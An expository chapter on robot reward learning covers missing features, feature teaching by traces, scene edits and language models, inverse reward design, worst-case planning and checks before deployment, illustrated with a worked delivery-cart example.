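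Segment weights, like a list with one feature per state, contain no information about other places. On a new street, the prediction depends entirely on the listed features. The Nottingham weight does not help with a second open gate in another town, although a feature for "gate that is always open" would. This is one of the reasons Barnes and colleagues rule out training in one region and deploying worldwide. Their evaluation could not reveal the problem because they split training and test trips by date, and both sets used the same road network. The gain of almost four points therefore applies to roads that people had already driven.

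### Why fit cannot choose among new features

The cart's choices at two sites contradicted every weighting of minutes and grass. Adding cycle crossings to the feature list resolves the contradiction, and a penalty of 1 per crossing gives each route its true total. But suppose three minutes of route B also run under trees, where the path is often icy, and no other route at either site has shade. A penalty of 1 per minute of shade then gives all five routes the same totals as a penalty of 1 per crossing. As with "avoid grass" and "avoid this spot", more trips at these sites cannot distinguish the two explanations, however many the cart makes.

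Many features unrelated to the demonstrator's reasons would also fit. A yes-or-no component can label the five routes in 32 ways, and 28 of these make all the demonstrator's choices optimal under some set of weights. All 28 can also reproduce a noisily rational demonstrator's route frequencies exactly, because three weights are enough to match three independent differences between routes. If the designer requires the penalties on minutes and grass to be at least zero, 12 still fit exactly. An algorithm choosing from a hundred irrelevant components would probably find many that fit the demonstrator's choices perfectly.

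The designer's list of components partly determines how the algorithm explains the behaviour. If the list includes shade but not crossings, the algorithm will attribute it to shade. If the list includes both, the algorithm's preference for simple rewards may determine which it picks, but what counts as simple depends on the list. If "shade" is a single component and a crossing must be built from "path ahead" and "marked for bicycles", a preference for short rules favours shade. If both are single components, the choice may depend on their units or their order on the list.

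Testing the reward on trips it was not fitted to helps only if those trips include places where the candidate features differ. For example, a third site might offer a sunny 7-minute route with four crossings, and an 8-minute route with no crossings but four minutes of shade.

| What the demonstrator dislikes | Cost of the sunny route | Cost of the shaded route | Trips by the shaded route at β = 1 |
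|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 11 | 8 | 95% |
| Shade | 7 | 12 | 0.7% |

A single trip by the shaded route multiplies the odds in favour of crossings by about 140. A thousand more trips at the first two sites could not do this. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof of a related general result, that the learned reward transfers even when the data do not fully identify it, provided the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent. The proof does not show which sites will distinguish two particular features. A designer who has never thought of shade has no reason to look for such a site, but the demonstrator knows what was wrong with route B.

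## Having people teach new features

The cart's demonstrator avoided route B because of the cycle path. A learner that detects a possible gap in its feature list could request help, but the questions that Merker and colleagues study would not fill the gap, because they concern features already on the list. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* introduced a way to teach a missing feature. The person leads the robot along several feature traces, which are paths from a high to a low value of the feature, and the robot uses these traces to learn how to measure the feature.

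Suppose a robot arm carries coffee over a laptop. A person can teach it the relevant feature with a trace that starts with the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves away until the person is comfortable with the distance. Similarly, the cart's demonstrator could start on the cycle path and steer away from it. Trips along route B could not show whether crossings or shade mattered, because the two occurred together. A trace can rule out shade by leaving the cycle path while staying under the trees, which someone simply making a delivery would have no reason to do.

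### From a push to a new feature

The robot learns the feature while it works.

1. A person pushes the arm. If the push gives a low estimate of β, the robot asks for traces.
2. A small neural network learns from the traces to turn raw measurements, such as the positions of joints and objects, into a feature value between 0 and 1.
3. The robot adds this feature to its list with a weight of zero.
4. The robot returns to the original push, adjusts the weights using the longer list, and plans a new path.

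The last step uses the ordinary update for corrections, which changes each penalty in proportion to the change in its feature's total. If the push lowers the total for closeness to the laptop from 6 to 2, and the step size α is 0.5, the penalty on closeness rises from 0 to 2. Bobu and colleagues update only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, which at this point is the new one. So if the person also wanted the arm to slow down, the robot learns nothing about speed from that push.

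People find it hard to put a number on a feature, but they can easily keep moving away from a laptop. The training therefore uses only the order of the states along each trace. Let φ(s) be the network's output for state s. The model takes the probability that s has a higher feature value than s′ to be

P(s ≻ s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)),

which allows for an unsteady hand. The network minimises the loss

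L = −Σ ln P(s ≻ s′) − ½ Σ [ln P(s ≻ s′) + ln P(s′ ≻ s)].

The first sum covers every pair of states within a trace, with s the earlier of the two, and makes the feature fall along the trace. The second covers pairs of starting states and pairs of end states from different traces. It is lowest when the two values in each pair are equal, so it makes all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. If a trace starts or ends partway between those values, the person can give a rating.

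A trace of 11 states contains 11 × 10/2 = 55 ordered pairs, so ten traces contain 550. The ten starting states form 45 pairs and the ten end states another 45, for a total of 640 comparisons. Because the ordered pairs far outnumber the start and end pairs, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* repeats each start or end pair five times in the training data and multiplies its loss by ten.

The total number of comparisons overstates how much the person has taught. Ten comparisons between neighbouring states imply the other 45 in the same trace, and repeating one trace ten times adds almost nothing. The order of the states also doesn't determine how far apart their values are. For a trace of three states, the values 1, 0.9 and 0 have the same loss as 1, 0.1 and 0, but the middle state is nearly as bad as the starting state in the first set and nearly harmless in the second. Demonstrations cannot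 correct this later by changing the feature's weight, because the weight scales all the values by the same factor.

### Experiments with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues first had an expert, someone who knew the algorithm, teach six features to an arm with seven joints:

- height above the table
- how far a cup is from upright
- closeness to a laptop
- closeness to a laptop that stands somewhere new during testing
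- closeness to a person, with a zone that reaches further in front than to the side
- closeness to either of two objects, with a smaller penalty for passing between them

The researchers collected 20 traces per feature, or 40 for the relocated laptop and the pair of objects. They then trained networks on random subsets of the traces and measured the squared error over 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. As the number of traces rose, the error fell (p < 0.0001) and the results depended less on which traces were used. Four traces were enough for the table and the laptop. With ten, the feature for the two objects had the right general shape but lacked detail. The distance features were all straight-line functions of distance, so the experiment provides little evidence about feature values that change unevenly with distance.

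Raw measurements caused much of the difficulty. A full description of the scene uses 97 numbers, but the seven joint angles and the positions of the objects determine the rest. With so few traces, the network often relied on the wrong numbers. For example, if the hand happens to turn as it moves away, its orientation predicts the order of the states as well as its distance from the laptop does.

Bobu and colleagues cut the inputs to 36 and then gave each network either positions or orientations, whichever suited the feature. When they gave the network for the two objects only the nine numbers it needed, it learned the missing detail. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* also describes a method for choosing between positions and orientations automatically. It chose correctly in about 85% of experiments, but a wrong choice made the learned feature worse. Even when a feature is learned instead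 of written by hand, the designer still has to select its inputs.

Instead of teaching features, people can give full demonstrations, which are used to train a neural network to predict the reward from raw measurements. Bobu and colleagues compared the two approaches on three tasks, each with one missing feature. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and a listed one, and zero weight to a second listed feature. The feature-teaching method received up to ten traces, and the neural network received up to ten demonstrations, which contained more states. The reward built on a taught feature was closer to the true one for every amount of data (p < 0.0001). Its error kept falling with more traces, while the error of the raw-measurement reward did not consistently fall with more demonstrations. The taught feature also led to better paths on 100 new pairs of start and goal positions.

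Ten demonstrations are very few for training a neural network, and Bobu and colleagues concede that more might close the gap. Their method is meant for people who would rather not provide the extra demonstrations.

Twelve people with no experience of the method then taught the table, laptop and person features with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they moved a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference from the expert's features was not significant (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. The reward learned from these features and an expert's pushes was still better than the one learned from raw measurements and expert demonstrations on the real arm.

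Participants mostly said that they knew which traces to give and that their frustration came from the mouse. Eleven of the twelve were men, all had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters told them which features to teach.

### Teaching every feature from scratch

In the 2022 extension, the robot starts with no features. A person teaches each feature with up to ten traces and then gives one to three full demonstrations. The robot learns the weights from these demonstrations by maximum entropy. The comparison method learns from raw measurements and gets 10 demonstrations for rewards with one feature, 20 for two features and 30 for three.

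When an expert taught the features, the reward learned from them was closer overall to the true reward than the one learned from raw measurements. But when the true reward depended only on height above the table, the raw-measurement method eventually learned it well and produced equally good paths. The taught features led to significantly better paths only when Bobu and colleagues left that task out of the analysis.

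The taught list had no reliable advantage when it used the twelve participants' features. The same features had helped when only one was missing, which suggests that errors add up when a reward contains several taught features. Bobu and colleagues point out that the comparison favoured the other method, since all its demonstrations came from an expert using the real arm. Even so, a designer who already has a few good features would probably do better to keep them and have people teach only the missing ones.

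### Which feature to teach first

When a person could teach several features, Haug and colleagues propose choosing greedily, each time teaching the feature that most lowers the teaching risk. Teaching risk is the share of the true weights in directions the learner cannot observe.

Suppose the cart's demonstrator also dislikes kerbs, with a penalty of 0.5 each, and the feature list contains neither crossings nor kerbs. The penalties of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 form a vector of length 1.80. The part missing from the list, crossings and kerbs, has length 1.12, so the risk is 1.12 / 1.80 = 0.62.

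| Feature taught first | Teaching risk afterwards |
|---|---|
| Kerbs | 0.55 |
| Crossings | 0.28 |
| Obstacles, counting crossings and kerbs alike | 0.20 |

The combined count does best, even though it treats a kerb as equal to a crossing, because a penalty of 0.75 per obstacle is fairly close to both true penalties. If the teacher could choose any combination, the best choice would be the true reward, which would reduce the risk to zero in one step. Haug and colleagues therefore limit the teacher to a fixed set of features, such as the sensors a designer can afford or the quantities a person can explain. The rule also depends on units, because the risk does. If crossings were counted in tenths, the teacher would teach kerbs before crossings.

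To compare orders of teaching, Haug and colleagues generated 100 random grids of 20 by 20 cells, each with 70 teachable features. After each new feature, the learner imitated the demonstrator again. The learner performed significantly better when the teacher chose features by the greedy rule than when it chose them at random. A third method simulated the learner's training with each remaining feature and taught the one that gave the best result. It did slightly better than the greedy rule but took far longer, and it required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. To use the greedy rule, the teacher needs to know only the true weights and which directions the learner cannot see.

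A person at home cannot write down those weights. With the method of Bobu and colleagues, the order in which features are taught depends on what the person corrects first. This may often match the order by weight, because leaving out a feature with a large weight is more likely to cause behaviour that someone objects to.

### Moving the objects instead of the robot

A person who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop also lengthens the arm's path, changes its posture and moves it relative to the edge of the table. Any of these could be the reason for the correction. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable.

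To see why this helps, split the reward into a part that depends only on the motion and a part that also depends on the objects:

R = w₁·φ₁(motion) + w₂·φ₂(motion, objects).

A push changes both φ₁ and φ₂. When the motion stays fixed, φ₁ cannot change, so the edit must be about φ₂. This rules out speed, posture and path length as explanations. Moving only the laptop also rules out features that involve only other objects. It does not show which of the laptop's relations to other things matters, because the laptop may now be further from the cup and the wall as well as from the arm.

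People can also edit the scene to express preferences that no robot movement can, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop on the same table. Ngui and colleagues try two network designs for learning these features. The relational model scores each object separately, using its type, attributes such as "open" or "fragile", and its position relative to the robot's hand. Moving an object to the left changes this relative position in the same way as moving the hand to the right, so the model can learn from both kinds of trace. The graph models also connect the objects to each other, so they can represent an open cup beside a laptop.

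In the first experiment, a laptop was the only object to avoid. All the models learned this feature from robot traces, but only the relational model learned nearly the same feature from edits. The graph models marked too large an area as bad, and the original network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* could not learn the values from its inputs.

The second experiment put a harmless cup beside the laptop. Every model trained on robot traces learned to avoid the place where the two objects had stood, and none connected the feature with the laptop. The relational model learned something close to the true feature when trained on edits that moved the laptop away. This is good evidence that edits can distinguish between explanations that fit robot traces equally well. But robot traces recorded with the laptop in several places might also have done this, and Bobu and colleagues recommend varying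 the laptop's position in the traces when it may move.

The last experiment taught the robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues gave the robot traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one. The original network cannot distinguish the cups, so it learned the same feature for both. The graph models came close to the correct value of zero for the closed cup. Since this experiment used no edits, it is evidence for listing attributes as inputs, which people had to specify by hand. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, so it is still unknown how other people would edit a scene.

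### Features proposed in language

A language model can suggest a missing feature without anyone having to trace it. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with one feature, distance to the goal, and fits its weight to the demonstrations. It shows a language model a demonstration next to the best path under the current reward and asks which feature explains the difference. The language model names a feature and writes code to compute it. The method adds the feature, refits the weights and repeats until the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration.

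In the cart example, the comparison would be between C, which the demonstrator took, and B, which a learner that penalizes minutes and grass equally would choose. A language model with a map could identify either the cycle path or the shade as the relevant difference, and would then have to choose between them using its general knowledge of what people dislike.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on small grids and a simulated arm. On the grids, it earned at least 99% of the possible reward in new scenes. The table shows the arm's results after the relevant object had moved, scored from 0 (the worst path) to 1 (the best).

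| Missing feature | Comparing paths | Features from the task description | Features and weights from the description | Raw measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Cup orientation | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Distance to person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Comparing paths helped most with the laptop and hardly at all with the person. Given only a description, the language model tended to propose many irrelevant features. This problem was worse in a cluttered room, where Peng and colleagues tested a four-legged robot on tasks such as watering a plant.

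In the experiments, the method used the true features to compare the two paths and decide when to stop adding features. This made the decision easier than it would be in practice, because a real robot does not have the true features. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead.

A feature list that can only grow eventually accumulates features that no longer matter. Researchers at MIT and New York University address this problem in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026). A person watches the robot and types a correction, such as a request not to spill coffee on the laptop. A language model then adds a feature, widens an existing one (from "laptop" to "electronics") or removes an irrelevant one. Demonstrations still determine the weights on the features.

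The researchers compared this with three other methods on 9-by-9 grids whose feature lists were wrong in different ways. The columns show which changes each list needed, and the scores again run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Add | Widen | Add and remove | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features (Peng and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and only removes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
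| Asks for a new list in one request | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Adds, widens and removes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In tasks where a simulated arm received five corrections in a row, the full method learned the reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. All the methods used GPT-4o, as Peng and colleagues had in 2024. A current model might not need separate steps, so the comparison is better evidence that feature lists need all three kinds of change than that a language model needs separate instructions for each.

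Twelve people also typed corrections for three of the methods. They rated the full method significantly higher on task performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended effects than the method that only adds features. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. The experimenters assigned the preferences that participants taught, and these were conventional, such as keeping a candle away from paper.

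*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that the approach fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Someone may want the robot to avoid the laptop because it holds the only copy of their thesis, but not mind coffee near the calculator. Widening the feature to all electronics would then be a mistake, because the new feature replaces the old one and no weight on it can treat the two objects differently. Peng, Bobu and colleagues, in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, add that what matters to a person may be hard to put into words. A trace has an advantage here because the person only has to show where the feature is high and low.

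### When the robot learns the wrong feature

Every form of teaching assumes that the person knows which feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues consider this reasonable when a correction prompted the request, since the person presumably knew why they pushed. But their participants taught features that the experimenters had described, which is easier than working out what bothered them about a movement. Some concepts, such as comfort, may be too abstract to trace.

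Binary features are also difficult to teach with traces. The cart is either on the cycle path or not, but a trace that leads ten metres away from the path ranks every state along the way by distance. The network may therefore learn closeness to the path rather than whether the cart is on it. Suppose that route C runs beside the path for a stretch without crossing it, so that the learned feature totals 0 on A, 3 on B and 1 on C. At the second site, which has no cycle path, the learned feature is zero everywhere.

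With this wrong feature, the learner can still exactly reproduce a noisily rational demonstrator's choices at both sites. To do so, it needs penalties of 1.83 per minute, 1.67 per ten metres of grass and 1.67 per unit of the new feature, when all three should be 1. At a third site, the cart can take an 8-minute route beside a cycle path, where the learned feature totals 2, or a 9-minute route away from it. The learner calculates total penalties of 18.0 and 16.5 and chooses the longer route, although the true totals are 8 and 9.

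Bobu and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether to accept a new feature. The first is to check whether β is now high enough. This would not catch the cart's mistake, because β, measured as the length of the fitted weight vector, is higher with the wrong feature (2.99) than with the right one (1.73). The second is to show the person the learned feature, or the behaviour it leads to, and let them decide. A map showing a penalty all along the cycle path would make the cart's error easy to see.

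The user study gives some reason to trust people's judgement. Participants who taught all three features better than average were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results (p = 0.001). But the comparison splits a group of only twelve people, and the experimenters had already shown them the correct form of each feature.

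## Using the learned reward in new surroundings

Weights that explain a demonstrator's behaviour at one site can fail at another. A listed feature such as doors may vary for the first time at the new site, or features that varied together may stop doing so, as closeness to the laptop and closeness to the cup did in the experiment by Ngui and colleagues.

Weights set by hand have the same weakness. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed published reward functions for self-driving cars and asked researchers how they had designed them. All eight teams that explained their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that this can overfit the reward to the test conditions.

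### Treating the weights as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat a designer's weights as evidence about the true ones. They call the written weights w̃ a proxy, and assume that the designer chose them because they lead to good behaviour in the training environment, the one the designer had in mind:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·μ̃).

Here w* is the true weight vector and μ̃ is the vector of feature expectations that the agent gets in the training environment when it plans with w̃. The parameter β now measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over the true weights:

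P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·μ̃) / Z(w*).

The normaliser Z(w*) sums exp(β w*·μ) over every proxy the designer could have written, where μ is the feature totals of the behaviour that proxy leads to. Each term requires solving a decision problem, so the full sum is impractical to compute. One approximation sums over a random sample of proxies. The other uses the maximum entropy normaliser, a sum over trajectories, and raises it to the power β. The second method is equivalent to running maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had given β demonstrations with feature totals μ̃.

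Suppose the cart's feature list includes gravel, but the original site has none. The designer writes penalties of 1 per minute, 1 per ten metres of grass and 0 for gravel, and the cart takes route B. For simplicity, assume the true penalty is 1 for a minute, 0, 1 or 3 for grass, and 0, 1 or 2 for gravel. All nine combinations are equally likely at first, and the designer could have written any of them. With β = 1, the proxy raises the probability that the true grass penalty is 1 from 33% to 74%. The three gravel penalties stay at 33% each because they all lead to the same behaviour at the original site. A designer who dislikes gravel could easily have written 0, having never seen the cart drive on it.

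### Planning with uncertain weights

At a new site, the cart can take a 5-minute route with 20 metres of gravel or an 8-minute paved route.

| True penalty for ten metres of gravel | Total for gravel route | Total for paved route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |

A cart that treats the proxy as the true reward chooses the gravel route. A cart that minimises the average total also chooses gravel, with an average of 7, because averaging over a distribution of weights is the same as planning with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weight vectors and choose the behaviour with the best worst case, which here is the paved route.

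*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with a different rule. An agent that plans with the average reward takes a shortcut across a tile of unknown reward, because the shortcut has a value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going around. When the agent plans with the average minus two standard deviations, the value of the shortcut drops to 2.7 and the agent goes around.

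The result of worst-case planning depends on where a feature's zero lies. Suppose the designer measures gravel relative to the gravel route, so that this route scores 0 and the paved one scores −2. The gravel route now has a total of 5 whatever the penalty is, and the paved route has a total of 8, 6 or 4. The difference between the routes is unchanged for each penalty, but the worst cases are now 5 and 8, so the cautious cart takes the gravel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points, and the average feature values from the training environment worked best. For the cart, that average is no gravel, so using it as the reference point makes the cart avoid gravel.

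They also found that picking the worst weights separately at each step was more robust than picking them once for the whole trajectory. A limited sample may not include a single weight vector that gives low reward to every unfamiliar terrain.

### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grids where a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the designer had not foreseen. They measured how often the robot entered lava.

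In the simplest version, lava had its own indicator, which was always zero in training. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors detected.

The harder versions had no lava indicator. Each cell produced 50 readings whose distribution depended on the terrain. The proxy reward was a weighted sum of these readings, which the designer fitted to 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass cells with intended rewards of 1, 0.1 and −0.2. Lava produced readings unlike those in the examples, so the proxy gave it an arbitrary reward. The cautious robot still avoided lava far better than one that followed the proxy literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes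 labelled lava as the target.

These results show that the method can detect unfamiliar terrain, but not how much caution hurts performance. This is because lava was the only new terrain, and a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score.

### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

An agent that is unsure about its weights can also ask the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) show the designer a small set of candidate reward functions and ask which would work best in the training environment.

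Their example is a program that buys flights for a customer, Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In the training environment, a $7 nonstop daytime flight is the best choice, and Alice tunes the weights until the program picks it. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never wrongly chose one. To reveal this preference, she can be offered two rewards that both ignore stops. With one, the program would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the one she wants most, but her choice of the second reward shows that she dislikes flying overnight. A designer who can write any reward reveals only her preferred behaviour, so restricting her choice gives more information about how she ranks the others.

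Mindermann and colleagues simulated designers in a flight-buying task and a grid with 20 hot or cold objects, then measured the reward lost in 100 new environments. Small random sets of candidate rewards did better than the original method after as few as five questions, although large sets did better at the start. Choosing the sets for their information gain helped further. The researchers did not test the method on people, who may find it hard to compare two rewards that both lead to bad behaviour.

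The designer's answers to these questions give no information about gravel, because no candidate reward makes the cart drive on gravel at a site that has none. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest designing new environments.

### Searching for revealing environments

He and Dragan (2021) take up that suggestion in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. After each round of design, their method samples possible environments and proposes the one with the highest expected information gain about the true weights. The designer then revises the reward, either for that environment alone or for all of them together. In the cart example, if the designer made no errors, the site with the 5-minute gravel route would yield 0.92 bits of information about the gravel penalty, and the original site would yield none.

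A designer who notices a missing feature can add it at this point. The method then recomputes the distribution from all the earlier designs, using the longer list of features. An old design provides evidence about the new feature's weight only if that feature varied in the environment the design was made for.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that merges into the left lane, with six features such as speed and distance to other cars. With simulated designers, the method produced better rewards than using random environments or environments made difficult by nearby cars and obstacles. Some of the useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward led to a crash.

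Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's own institution then designed rewards over four rounds. The rewards they designed with the proposed environments led to the fewest violations of seven criteria, such as colliding or leaving the road, in environments held back for testing. The experts also saw worse driving in the proposed environments than in the difficult ones. Some of this driving, such as narrowly missing another car, broke none of the criteria, so a search for violations alone would have overlooked it.

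The method needs a simulator and a realistic range of environments to search. If nobody includes gravel in that range, the search will never select it.

Villin and colleagues apply the same idea to demonstrations. Their learner first tries each available environment, then requests demonstrations where behaviour is most sensitive to the most uncertain weights. They prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from directions in the weights that no training environment reveals, and more demonstrations cannot reduce it.

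The table shows 100 times the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. The training environments differed from one another either to a similar degree or unevenly.

| Source of the demonstrations | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative environments, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, learning a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
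| One environment, copying actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions, so learning a reward does not by itself make behaviour transferable. But the features were indicators for single states and actions, and a short list of shared features might have transferred better. Choosing environments helped most when they differed unevenly. In a separate test with 100 mazes, a learner that chose its mazes did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The learner often chose mazes where the demonstrator could not reach any goal, because the demonstrator's aimless wandering showed that the ordinary cells all had the same reward.

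### What caution costs

If the three gravel penalties are equally likely, the cautious cart does worse than the one that plans with average weights, by an average of 1 per trip. Compared with that cart, it loses 3 by taking the paved route when the penalty is 0, loses 1 when it is 1, and gains 1 when it is 2. The loss may be worth accepting if gravel could wreck the cart, but not if the worst outcome is a slightly slower trip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect it would do better to use its uncertainty to ask follow-up questions.

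*UBP2* (2026), a method that learns from preferences, offers some evidence of this drawback. Penalising uncertain trajectories at test time substantially reduced success on most of its simulated robot tasks. The paper suggests that its uncertainty estimate is useful for exploration but a poor indicator of risk.

A feature list can limit excessive caution by ruling out far-fetched rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under some familiar reference behaviour. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, they prove that

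true gain ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²),

where G is the gain in proxy reward over the reference behaviour and D measures how far the new behaviour departs from it. With G = 1 and D = 3, the guaranteed gain is 0.28 at r = 0.9, but at r = 0.5 the bound allows a loss of 0.72. A planner that trusts its proxy less therefore stays closer to what it knows.

The second version considers only weighted sums of listed features with non-negative weights. It gave the best worst-case results when the true reward used those features. When the true reward also depended on unlisted features, such as political cost in a pandemic simulation, the second version's results got worse, while the unrestricted version's hardly did.

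Caution also fails when an unfamiliar danger doesn't change any feature. The robot could avoid lava, even with no lava indicator, because lava changed its 50 readings. A cart that measures only minutes and grass gets the same feature values with or without a cycle path, so the path can't make it more cautious. The wrong feature list can even narrow the learner's uncertainty. When Mindermann and colleagues' true reward included products of features but the learner assumed a plain weighted sum, the learner became nearly certain of its weights and still did badly in new environments.

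### Checks before deployment

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) propose a test of whether a robot's values align with the tester's when both rewards use the same features. The test starts from the inequalities that define the feasible weight set for the tester's best policy. It keeps those that compare a best action with a worse one and requires the robot's weights to satisfy them strictly, which rules out zero weights. Many of these inequalities are redundant, so the final test can be short. In a driving simulator, one six-question test using a simulated person's preferences classified every candidate reward correctly. A pilot using real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

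For the cart, it is enough to ask whether B is better than A and whether B is better than C. But a learner that treats ten metres of grass as equal to 1.2 minutes answers both questions correctly and still chooses wrongly between the 11-minute paved route and the 55 metres of lawn. Brown and colleagues prove that tests in two specially built environments can verify a reward for every environment with the same states, but the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in it.

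One of Knox and colleagues' checks is to compare the rewards for two outcomes when everyone agrees which is better. They calculated the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for one that stays parked. Seven of nine published reward functions gave the crash the higher total.

Another check finds how much risk a reward tolerates. Let p be the share of successful trips at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward:

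reward for parking = p × reward for success + (1 − p) × reward for crashing.

If parking earns 0, a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 10 and a crash halfway earns −90, then p, the probability of success at which driving and parking have the same expected reward, is 0.9. At that rate, the car completes nine trips for every one that ends in a crash, or one crash every 95 kilometres. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would score at least as well as parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds.

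*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that such checks are manual and hard to do in complex domains such as driving. It recommends generating critical scenarios automatically, as He and Dragan's search does. A designer with a short feature list can still do the following before moving a cart or robot to a new site.

| Check | Symptom of failure |
|---|---|
| Compare the new site's feature values with those in the recordings | A feature that never varied now does, or features that moved together come apart |
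| Plan with many weight vectors that fit the data | They lead to different routes |
| Score pairs of trips about which everyone agrees | The worse trip gets the higher reward |
| Calculate the accident rate at which driving is no better than staying parked | The rate is higher than people would accept |
| Show the demonstrator planned routes in the most revealing environments | The demonstrator objects to something that no listed feature measures |
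| Record a few of the demonstrator's trips at the new site | β drops, or the demonstrator takes routes that the model called unlikely |
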